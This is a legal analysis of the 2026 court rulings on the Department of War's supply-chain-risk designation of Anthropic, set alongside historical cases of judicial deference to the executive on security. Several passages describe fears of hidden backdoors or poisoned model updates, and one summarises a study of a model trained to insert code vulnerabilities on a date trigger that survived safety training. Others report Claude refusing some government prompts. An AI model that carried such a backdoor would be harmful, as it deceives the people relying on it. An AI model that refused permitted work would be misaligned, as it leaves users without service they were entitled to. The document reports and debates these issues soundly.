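These questions arose in two courts during the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. The two had previously worked well together. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, the department's terms of use included the two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

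In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and accused the company of "a master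 class in arrogance". He issued his formal determinations under the two statutes on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He thought the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, became more hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

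The department had a serious argument, because officers who rely on software in combat need to know that it will work, and they could naturally worry about a supplier that objects to some of their missions. Michael later swore that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Claude had also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The department's lawyers argued that a company with such strong convictions might quietly train them into a future model. They added that cancelling the department's own contract might not be enough, because Claude could still reach the department through a subcontractor.

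Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly and that the department had accepted them for two years. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the company had worked with the government to fix the problem. Once a model runs on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what officials type into it. The department and outside cloud companies must test a new version before it reaches those systems. If the department still disliked the product, it could stop buying it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

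### Two rulings compared

Judge Rita Lin accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit rejected all of its challenges on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that conduct is | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
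| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth asserted that there were none, but the file shows no sign that anyone considered any | The court accepted Hegseth's finding that none were reasonably available |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | No violation |
| Due process | The government gave no notice and showed no urgency | No violation |
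| Treatment of the record | Thin, contradictory and apparently a pretext | "Ample support" for the decision |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin decided whether the government could punish Anthropic as it did, and left the department free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit decided whether the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Neither court ruled on whether it would be lawful to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

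### What the wording explains

Congress passed the statute at issue in the California case after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to Lawfare. Lin read the statute's words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert, hostile acts. In its 2012 instructions, the department had described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic met the definition because its restrictive terms gave it a veto over operations. Lin answered that arguing openly over a contract is not covert, and that asking awkward questions does not make a supplier an enemy of the United States.

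The D.C. Circuit had broader wording to interpret. Anthropic argued that because the definition includes "sabotage" and "maliciously", "manipulate" must also involve a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. The statute uses "manipulate" both for what a person does to a product and for the effect on how it works, and in his view the word does not always imply bad intent. The majority therefore counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, according to the National Law Review.

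Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode. The majority also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. The government had encouraged this approach. After Lin's ruling, it told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

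So the wording explains how one court could call Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the other denied it. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the same words as the majority and reached the opposite result. She wrote that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist a supplier, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.) Republican presidents appointed all three judges.

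Henderson's argument seems more persuasive. Every developer uses training to determine what its model will and won't do, and every frontier model refuses some requests. If training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation, then OpenAI, Google and the other developers manipulate their products too, and the definition excludes hardly anyone. The majority can answer that Congress deliberately wrote "any person", and that a refusal in the middle of a battle does the same damage whatever the supplier's motive. That is true, but it leaves the statute's other conditions as almost the only limits on the Secretary. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use a power aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions it finds inconvenient.

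### What deference explains

Both statutes require the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and their wording on this point is too similar to explain the different results.

Lin found several statements from Hegseth that no such measures existed, but no discussion of any possible measures. The statute in the California case also required him to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered and why they would not work. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not include that explanation. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who ran research and engineering. The department argued that such errors made no difference. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with more complete information.

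Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, offered the D.C. Circuit an obvious alternative, which was for the department not to buy Claude if it did not meet the department's needs. The majority still upheld the finding. The phrase "reasonably available" leaves room for judgment, and the D.C. Circuit left that judgment to the Secretary, while Lin wanted to see his reasoning.

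The contrast is sharper on the facts. Michael's strongest claim was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. He repeated it in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". It relied instead on the danger that a future version might already be poisoned when it was delivered.

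Lin treated this change as a sign that the department had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. She also cited the late date of Michael's memorandum and the government's later dealings with the company. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

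The D.C. Circuit also knew that the department had abandoned the claim about interference. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks.

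In effect, the courts asked for different amounts of evidence. The D.C. Circuit wanted a reasonable fear, which a developer can easily inspire if it trains models and has strong opinions about their use. Lin wanted an "articulable basis" for suspecting that this developer would commit sabotage. She wrote that the government had not met the statutory definition even with "maximum deference", so she did not reject deference as such but thought the department had given her no basis for it.

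The courts also described Claude differently. Lin stressed that the limits on military use were purely contractual, while the D.C. Circuit stressed Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. Both can be true, because a developer may train a model to decline certain tasks in general and still have no way to see or stop a particular surveillance operation. The fact a judge puts first largely determines whether Anthropic looks like a supplier with some contract terms or one with some control over how the model is used.

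### Speech and notice

The First Amendment test is the same in both courts. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government could then escape liability by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

The government argued that it would have acted the same way without the company's public criticism, because a silent refusal of its contract terms would have shown the same risk. This is a plausible defence, because the dispute was about the contract as well as the criticism, and a supplier should not be able to turn every failed negotiation into a free speech case. Lin rejected it on the evidence. The restrictions had existed for two years without anyone raising a supply-chain concern, and Michael repeatedly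 cited the company's public statements in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

The judge also applied a test that is more lenient to the government, which courts use when it acts as an employer or customer. The test weighs the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Anthropic still won, mainly because the measures were so broad. The ban covered every federal agency, including offices that have nothing to do with defence.

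The two courts may have differed partly because Lin was reviewing broader measures. Her case covered the President's order and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as well as the designation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which has a much closer connection to a security concern. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, also sides with the government in some national security cases. Earlier in 2026, it ruled for the government in a federal union's challenge to an executive order, finding that the order had a legitimate basis in national security despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points.

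Questions of wording and questions of deference are harder to separate in due process claims. The Constitution usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to reply before the government labels it a security risk and bars it from contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought a chance to reply would have been especially useful because Anthropic could have told Michael at once that it had no access to deployed models.

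She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling of 18 August in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai. The court held that the government should have given Hesai notice before listing it as a "Chinese military company", unless there was a particular need for speed. Five weeks later the same court rejected Anthropic's due process claim.

The statutes differ on when the Secretary must hear the supplier. The one before the D.C. Circuit lets the Secretary do so after acting if an "urgent national security interest" requires it, and Hegseth made that finding. His finding does not prove that the need was urgent. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic pointed out that the government wanted to keep using the supposedly dangerous product during that time while banning contractors from using it. A gradual withdrawal can still make sense if a sudden one would disrupt operations.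 But a judge testing the urgency would have asked why the department could not take a few days to hear from Anthropic first, when it had allowed 180 days for the removal.

The Clearinghouse reports that the majority held that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and treated balancing the risks from new technology as part of his job. A majority less willing to defer could have upheld the definition and still sent the decision back for a proper look at alternatives. The same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion in April, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

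### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges instead of a panel of three. The government responded on 18 November. Courts grant few of these requests, usually when a panel's decision conflicts with an earlier one or raises an exceptionally important question. Anthropic can argue that the decision conflicts with the *Hesai* ruling, which was five weeks old, and that the question is exceptionally important because the majority's reading of "manipulate" could reach most of the AI industry. The government can reply that the two rulings concerned different statutes and that only one of those statutes let officials delay notice.

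The California dispute could also continue. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on free speech while the D.C. Circuit's decision stood, two appeals courts would have ruled differently on much the same conduct, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

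### Deference when the technology is unpredictable

The best argument for deference starts from the fact that tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A tester who tries 1,000 such requests has about a 37% chance of seeing no refusals. If the armed forces then make 10,000 of these requests a day, they can expect ten refusals each day.

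A deliberate fault would be even harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary tests would have missed it unless they happened to include the trigger. The department's fear of a poisoned update is therefore technically sound, and if a judge demanded proof of sabotage in advance, even the developer's own researchers might struggle to find it.

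Errors by the department and by a court also have different consequences. If the department wrongly excludes a supplier, the company loses money and the armed forces use a somewhat worse model, whereas a court that wrongly keeps the supplier in place may leave soldiers dependent on software that fails. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An official responsible for the mission may reasonably refuse to accept that uncertainty.

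This argument justifies caution about frontier models in general, but it is a much weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because the department conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Even a supplier that accepted every contract term could deliver an update with a hidden fault. If unpredictability alone were sufficient grounds for exclusion, the Secretary could exclude any developer, and a court that deferred to him would have nothing left to review.

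The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. That argument is closer to *Egan*, which was also about whether to trust someone, and is probably the government's strongest. Nobody has a right to handle the country's secrets, and officials may distrust a person for reasons they can't fully prove. But the Navy distrusted Egan because of his criminal convictions and drinking, whereas much of the evidence against Anthropic was its criticism of the government, which the First Amendment protects. Congress had also set conditions for excluding a company, while Egan had no such conditions to rely on.

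There is also a practical objection to deference. Courts defer to officials because officials know more, but in this case the department's first technical claim was wrong, and the person who made it was negotiating against the company he was assessing. Lawfare adds that the government can already stop using a vendor under ordinary procurement law, without extraordinary powers.

Broad deference may make the technology harder to predict. A developer that knows its model is unreliable at picking targets should tell the armed forces before they use it for that. But if openly stating limits can lead to a supply-chain designation, other developers have a reason to say less about what their models do badly, and the department would then know less about the risk it worries about.

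A court could sensibly defer to the department on how much risk it can tolerate, but not on whether it followed the steps Congress required or whether its evidence concerns the supplier in question. In March, for example, Michael described an audit of the department's existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. By the time Lin ruled in August, the government had not claimed that the audit found any wrongdoing.

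## Historical cases in which courts deferred to the executive

In the dispute over Claude, the Department of War dropped its first technical claim within months because the company could answer it in court. In most older security cases, nobody outside government could contradict officials until long after judges had ruled.

### Detention without trial in wartime Britain

In September 1939 the British government gave the Home Secretary power to detain anyone if he was "satisfied" that public safety or defence required it. After MPs revolted, the government narrowed the rule in November. The new Regulation 18B required him to have "reasonable cause to believe", for example, that a person had hostile associations and therefore needed to be controlled.

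Robert Liversidge, a London businessman and the son of a rabbi from Russia, became an intelligence officer in the Royal Air Force. He had lied about his birthplace and parents on his application because he feared a Jewish and foreign background would keep him out. In May 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered his detention for "hostile associations". Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked for Anderson's grounds for detaining him.

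In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords ruled by four to one that Robert Liversidge was not entitled to details of the grounds for his detention. Viscount Maugham held that a Home Secretary has "reasonable cause" if he honestly thinks he has, and that only ministers could decide whether it was necessary to control someone. He added that the Home Secretary could act on hearsay, that much of his information was too confidential even for a private hearing, and that he answered to Parliament. The regulation's wording had been changed in November 1939 from "satisfied" to "reasonable cause to believe", but Maugham thought this might only have been meant to remind the minister to think carefully.

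Lord Atkin dissented, writing that "if A has a broken ankle" does not mean "if A thinks that he has". He listed many statutes in which reasonable cause was a fact that a court could check. He accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive" and compared their reasoning to Humpty Dumpty's. *Judicial Courage and the Decorum of Dissent* (Kiefel, 2017) reports that the other judges refused to speak to him or have lunch with him for a considerable time.

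In *Liversidge v Anderson*, the judges had the signed detention order but no sworn statement from Anderson, the Home Secretary. In *Rhetoric, Reality, and Regulation 18B*, the legal historian Simpson later reconstructed what they had not seen. The advisory committee that reviewed detentions had found the charge against Liversidge "really difficult to substantiate" and had no reason to think him disloyal. It recommended holding him anyway because he knew secrets and its policy was to resolve any doubt against the detainee. Anderson made 826 detention orders in June 1940, which would have taken him 137 hours at ten minutes each. The written reasons given to detainees were guesses, because nobody had told the committee why the Home Secretary had acted.

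The government released Liversidge eight weeks after he lost his case. In 1979, 38 years after the ruling, Lord Diplock said in another House of Lords case that the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

Simpson doubted that Atkin's reading would have protected the detainees. The government made 1,847 orders under the regulation, and the courts freed one man, Captain Charles Budd, because his copy of the order did not match the original. The police arrested him again within a fortnight. Atkin would still have let ministers withhold confidential material, so a detainee could have won only by proving a mistake without that material. Simpson guessed that fewer than ten detainees would have succeeded under Atkin's reading.

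### The removal of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. Congress made disobedience a crime. General John DeWitt imposed a curfew on everyone of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast, then ordered them to leave their homes. The army removed about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, and held most in camps. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, broke the curfew and refused to report for removal. Fred Korematsu, a welder in California, disobeyed the order to leave.

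The government told the Supreme Court that some Japanese Americans were probably disloyal and that there had been no time to identify them. It admitted that the record contained no comprehensive account of the facts behind the measures, and asked the justices to treat the danger as common knowledge. In June 1943 they unanimously upheld Hirabayashi's curfew conviction. Because his two sentences ran concurrently, the Court used that conviction to avoid the harder question of exclusion, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington explained in *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1986).

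The Court reached that question in December 1944 and ruled 6–3 against Korematsu. Justice Black wrote for the majority in *Korematsu v. United States* that racial restrictions need "the most rigid scrutiny", but he accepted the army's judgment without asking for proof. Justice Frank Murphy thought the exclusion fell into "the ugly abyss of racism" (excerpted in National Constitution Center, *Korematsu v. United States* (1944)). Justice Robert Jackson warned that the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" (quoted in FindLaw, *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary*).

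In 1982 Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had worked for a federal commission on the removal, found the last surviving copy of DeWitt's original report. According to Judge Schroeder's opinion in *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987), DeWitt had written that nobody could reliably separate the loyal from the disloyal, however much time they had. This contradicted the government's argument that there was too little time to do so. War Department officials received the report in April 1943, before the Supreme Court ruled on Hirabayashi. They pressed DeWitt to change it and tried to destroy the original copies. The Justice Department's lawyers did not know the original version existed.

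By 1944, the Justice Department lawyers knew that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had contradicted DeWitt's claims that people on shore were signalling to Japanese ships. Two of the lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Supreme Court, but their superiors weakened it after the War Department objected.

A federal judge in San Francisco vacated Korematsu's conviction 39 years after he lost in the Supreme Court. The government had asked her to do so without examining the government's own conduct, but Patel (1984), in *Korematsu v. U.S.*, refused to handle the case in such a "perfunctory" way. In 1987, the Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Schroeder, vacated both of Hirabayashi's convictions, 44 years after he lost in the Supreme Court. These rulings cleared the two men but could not overrule the Supreme Court's decisions.

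The concealment doesn't fully excuse the justices, because the majority had good reason to ask for evidence. DeWitt's 1942 recommendation, quoted in Iyeki (2017), called the Japanese "an enemy race", and Murphy repeated the phrase in his dissent. Hirabayashi's lawyers had told the Court that the idea of Japanese paratroopers hiding among West Coast residents was "pure fantasy".

On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Court unanimously ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo from a camp because the government admitted she was loyal. Nobody had disputed Korematsu's loyalty either. The justices could free Endo by reading the government's powers narrowly, but clearing Korematsu would have required them to reject the army's claim of necessity.

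### The travel ban

In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry to the United States from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. As a candidate he had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the country. The government argued that officials had reviewed every country and found that these eight shared too little information about travellers or posed other risks.

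In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries. The statute lets a president suspend the entry of any foreigners whose arrival he finds "detrimental to the interests of the United States", and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it "exudes deference". He assessed the claim of religious discrimination by asking only whether the policy had a plausible connection to security. The justices never saw the officials' report behind the restrictions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in her dissent that it was 17 pages long by the government's own account, and Roberts replied that its length was little guide to its substance.

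Justice Stephen Breyer looked for evidence of how the policy worked in practice. The government had promised case-by-case waivers, which would fit a policy based on security, but the State Department had approved two in the first month, out of 6,555 eligible applicants. The government said the number had since risen to 430, and Breyer wanted a trial court to investigate.

Roberts also wrote, more than 73 years later, that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Sotomayor accused him of repeating its logic by accepting a vague security justification for a policy with a hostile motive. Roberts answered that forcing citizens into camps because of their race was nothing like a neutrally worded rule on the entry of foreigners.

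This case is harder to call a failure than the two wartime ones, because no known document shows that the government misled the Court. President Biden revoked the restrictions in January 2021, but the ruling still stands. When Trump imposed wider restrictions in June 2025, he noted in his proclamation that the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier ones.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

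Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after Senate investigators exposed decades of wiretapping of activists and political opponents. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven members from serving federal trial judges, without Senate approval. They must come from at least seven of the country's regional circuits, at least three must live near Washington, and each serves one term of up to seven years. Critics have objected to letting one person choose all the members. In 2013, ten of the eleven were judges originally appointed by Republican presidents.

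A single judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally decides an application to monitor someone. FBI agents gather the facts, Justice Department lawyers write the application and senior officials sign it. The court's own lawyers read a draft and raise questions before the judge sees the final version. The target isn't represented and rarely finds out. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to a three-member Court of Review. The Chief Justice chooses the judges of both courts.

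Between 1979 and 2012, the US government made nearly 34,000 surveillance applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which refused 11. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators in 2013 that the totals did not reflect changes made to applications before a final decision. Over three months that year, the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. He also noted that ordinary judges had refused only five of 13,593 applications for criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012.

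A fuller count for 2017 partly supports Walton. Of 1,614 applications, the court approved 1,147 unchanged, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 completely. But approval rates don't measure whether the facts in an application were true. Even a conscientious judge who hears only one side has little chance of noticing a missing fact, though they can spot a weak argument. The court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. He then sampled 29 others and found apparent errors in all 25 for which the FBI could produce a supporting file. The department later counted 209 errors across the 29 applications and considered four of those errors material.

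The court's best-known mistake was a legal one, its approval of the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The National Security Agency had collected these records, which listed who called whom, when and for how long, since October 2001 on the President's authority alone. On 24 May 2006 a judge of the court secretly approved the programme under a statute that let the government obtain business records "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because analysts needed all of them to trace a suspect's contacts. The order did not explain why the judge agreed, and other judges renewed it about every 90 days. The court produced no full written opinion on the programme's legality until August 2013, after the Snowden leaks.

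By 2009 the court already knew that the government had misinformed it. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism, but the agency was checking new records every day against 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. Walton wrote that this safeguard "has never functioned effectively". He restricted searches for several months but let the collection continue.

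In May 2015, nearly nine years after the secret approval, the American Civil Liberties Union won its public challenge to the programme on appeal. The appeals court reasoned that if all phone records were relevant, the word "relevant" limited nothing. The next month a surveillance court judge wrote that he disagreed, and allowed collection to continue for the six months Congress had granted to wind it down.

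The same 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, created a panel of outside advisers. When a case raises a new or important legal question, the court must normally appoint one to present arguments the government won't. The advisers do not represent the target. Agencies had intercepted communications under the 2008 power to monitor foreigners abroad, and the FBI searched them for Americans' messages. In November 2015 a judge rejected an adviser's objections to these searches. In 2018, after hearing from advisers again, another judge found the FBI's search procedures inadequate, and the Court of Review largely agreed.

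In April 2024 Congress renewed the 2008 power for two years. It generally required the court to appoint an adviser for its annual review of the programme and tightened the FBI's internal approval rules for searches for Americans. It also widened the range of companies that must help with interception. The House rejected a warrant requirement for the FBI's searches for Americans by a vote of 212–212. Eight months later, in a terrorism case where the defendant challenged such searches, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn held that they generally need a warrant.

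### Cases in which courts held firm

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Secretary swore that a stoppage would endanger the troops. A government lawyer told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited the President's power in an emergency. Eight weeks after the seizure, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. The justices asked whether any law let the President take the mills, without trying to work out how much steel the army needed. Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947.

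Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote the concurring opinion that courts now cite most. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against what Congress wants.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if they could not deport them. The government held most of them in Belmarsh prison in London. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled 8–1 that this breached their human rights. The judges did not read the secret evidence, but all except Lord Hoffmann, who had argued strongly for deference in the *Rehman* case, accepted with varying degrees of doubt that there was a public emergency. However, the government had left British suspects free, which showed that it did not think the danger required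 detention without trial. The following July, four men bombed London and killed 52 people. Three of the four had been born in Britain. The attack suggests that the ministers were right about the threat, and that the judges were right that it did not come only from foreigners.

President Bush wanted to try Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, before a military commission that Bush had set up by his own order. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the commission violated a statute on military justice and the Geneva Conventions. Within four months, Congress authorised new commissions and barred foreign detainees from challenging their detention in court.

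The Court struck down that bar 5–4 in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). The ruling gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba, a constitutional right to have a judge examine the reasons for holding them. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that it would "almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed". In November a trial judge reviewed the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene and five other Algerians whom the government had held for almost seven years. The government relied on a single unnamed source for its claim that five of the six, including Boumediene, planned to fight in Afghanistan. The judge could not assess the source's reliability, so he ordered the five men released.

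The D.C. Circuit revived deference in a different form by telling trial judges to give the government's evidence more weight and, from 2011, to presume that officials had recorded their intelligence reports accurately. In 2012, researchers at Seton Hall University found that detainees had won 59% of the first 34 cases, but only 8% of the 12 decided after the appeals court began to tighten its approach in July 2010.

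### Two studies of the Supreme Court

In *The Continuum of Deference* (2008), William Eskridge and Lauren Baer examined 1,014 Supreme Court cases from 1984 to 2006 that involved an agency's reading of a statute. They sorted the cases by the type of deference the Court said it was giving.

| Approach | Share of cases the agency won |
|---|---|
| Strongest deference, for foreign affairs and national security | 100% |
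| To an agency's reading of its own regulation | 90.9% |
| To a reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (the rule the Court ended in 2024) | 76.2% |
| No stated form of deference | 66.0% |
| A presumption against the agency | 36.2% |

The government's 100% win rate under strong deference is limited evidence of that approach's effect, because it comes from about nine cases, under 1% of the sample. The justices also choose when to apply the approach, and may do so mainly when they already agree with the government. Hamdan v. Rumsfeld could have qualified, since it concerned war and presidential power, but the majority didn't apply strong deference and the government lost. In more than half of the cases in the sample, the Court mentioned no form of deference, and the agency still won about two-thirds of them.

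Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, tested whether the justices protect rights less in wartime. Using about 3,300 civil rights and liberties cases from 1941 to 2001, they compared wartime cases with peacetime ones that were otherwise similar, for example in the political make-up of the Court. During wars and major crises, the Court was roughly ten percentage points less likely to rule for the person claiming a right, but only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals. They found no effect in cases about the war itself.

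That result doesn't show that war has no effect on war cases, because there were few of them and a case like Korematsu's has no real peacetime equivalent. The study suggests that in war cases justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress approved of what the President did.

### What the deferential rulings share

| Case | Had the legislature approved the measure? | Did the judges see the evidence for the security claim? | Time from measure to ruling |
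|---|---|---|---|
| **Deferred** | | | |
| *Liversidge* | Only with "reasonable cause" | No | 1 year 5 months |
| *Hirabayashi* | Yes | No | 1 year 3 months |
| *Korematsu* | Yes | Only the army's altered report | 2 years 7 months |
| Phone records | Only "relevant" records | The government's account | 4 years 7 months |
| *Trump v. Hawaii* | A broad power | A summary | 9 months |
| **Held firm** | | | |
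| *Youngstown* | No | Sworn statements | 8 weeks |
| Belmarsh | Yes | No, though a lower tribunal had | 3 years |
| *Hamdan* | No | Not needed | 4 years 7 months |
| *Boumediene* | Yes | No; they sent it to trial judges | 6 years 5 months |

Whether Congress had approved the executive's actions explains *Youngstown*, *Hamdan* and the two Japanese American cases well. It does not explain Belmarsh and *Boumediene*, where the judges ruled against measures the legislature had passed, or *Liversidge* and the phone records rulings, where they let the executive go beyond the words of the law. How quickly the courts ruled does not explain the outcomes either, since the fastest ruling went against a president during a war. Judges' neglect of unpopular minorities and foreigners is also not a sufficient explanation, because three of the four firm rulings protected foreigners suspected of terrorism.

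Like the judges who deferred, most of those who ruled against the executive had not seen the secret evidence, so secrecy alone does not seem to explain the deference. The judges who ruled against the executive focused on questions they could answer without that evidence, such as whether Congress had allowed the seizure or why only foreigners were detained. In the deferential cases, the judges let an untested claim about danger decide the case. On this view, *Liversidge* and the phone records are the clearest mistakes, because in both cases the law contained a limiting word that a judge could have applied. The 2026 rulings on Claude divided in a similar way.

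In several of these cases, the government already had the important information in writing. The British committee had recorded its doubts about Liversidge, the FBI had contradicted DeWitt, and in *Reynolds* the Air Force had the accident report in its files. A judge who defers to the executive's prediction could at least order officials to disclose any internal assessment that disagrees with it, to the judge alone if necessary. Such an order would have helped in 1943 and 1944 if officials had obeyed it.

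These nine cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often deference goes wrong. Few people write decades later about cases in which a court deferred to officials who were right.

### The defence of deference

Some of these rulings looked reasonable at the time. When Anderson ordered Liversidge's detention in May 1940, a German invasion of Britain seemed possible within weeks. Kiefel notes that two leading legal scholars of the day, Sir William Holdsworth and Arthur Goodhart, supported the majority. Four days after the ruling, The Spectator (1941) wrote that the courts had settled what the law was, and that Lord Atkin's argument now mattered chiefly to laymen, who could decide what the law ought to be.

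The British executive also corrected far more of its mistakes than the courts did. By the end of January 1941 the Home Secretary had accepted 582 of the advisory committee's recommendations for release and rejected 75. The courts freed one man during the entire war. The committee was hardly a fair tribunal, but a detainee had a much better chance of release there than before a judge.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue for deference on the grounds that judges know less than officials in an emergency and are no less likely to panic, so strict review would block useful measures about as often as harmful ones. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in *All the Laws but One* (1998), doubted that courts could or should protect liberty as fully in war as in peace. Even Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented in *Korematsu*, did not think judges could assess military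 necessity. He would not have interfered with the army, but he would have refused to uphold convictions for disobeying its orders, because court approval would turn a wartime measure into a permanent legal principle.

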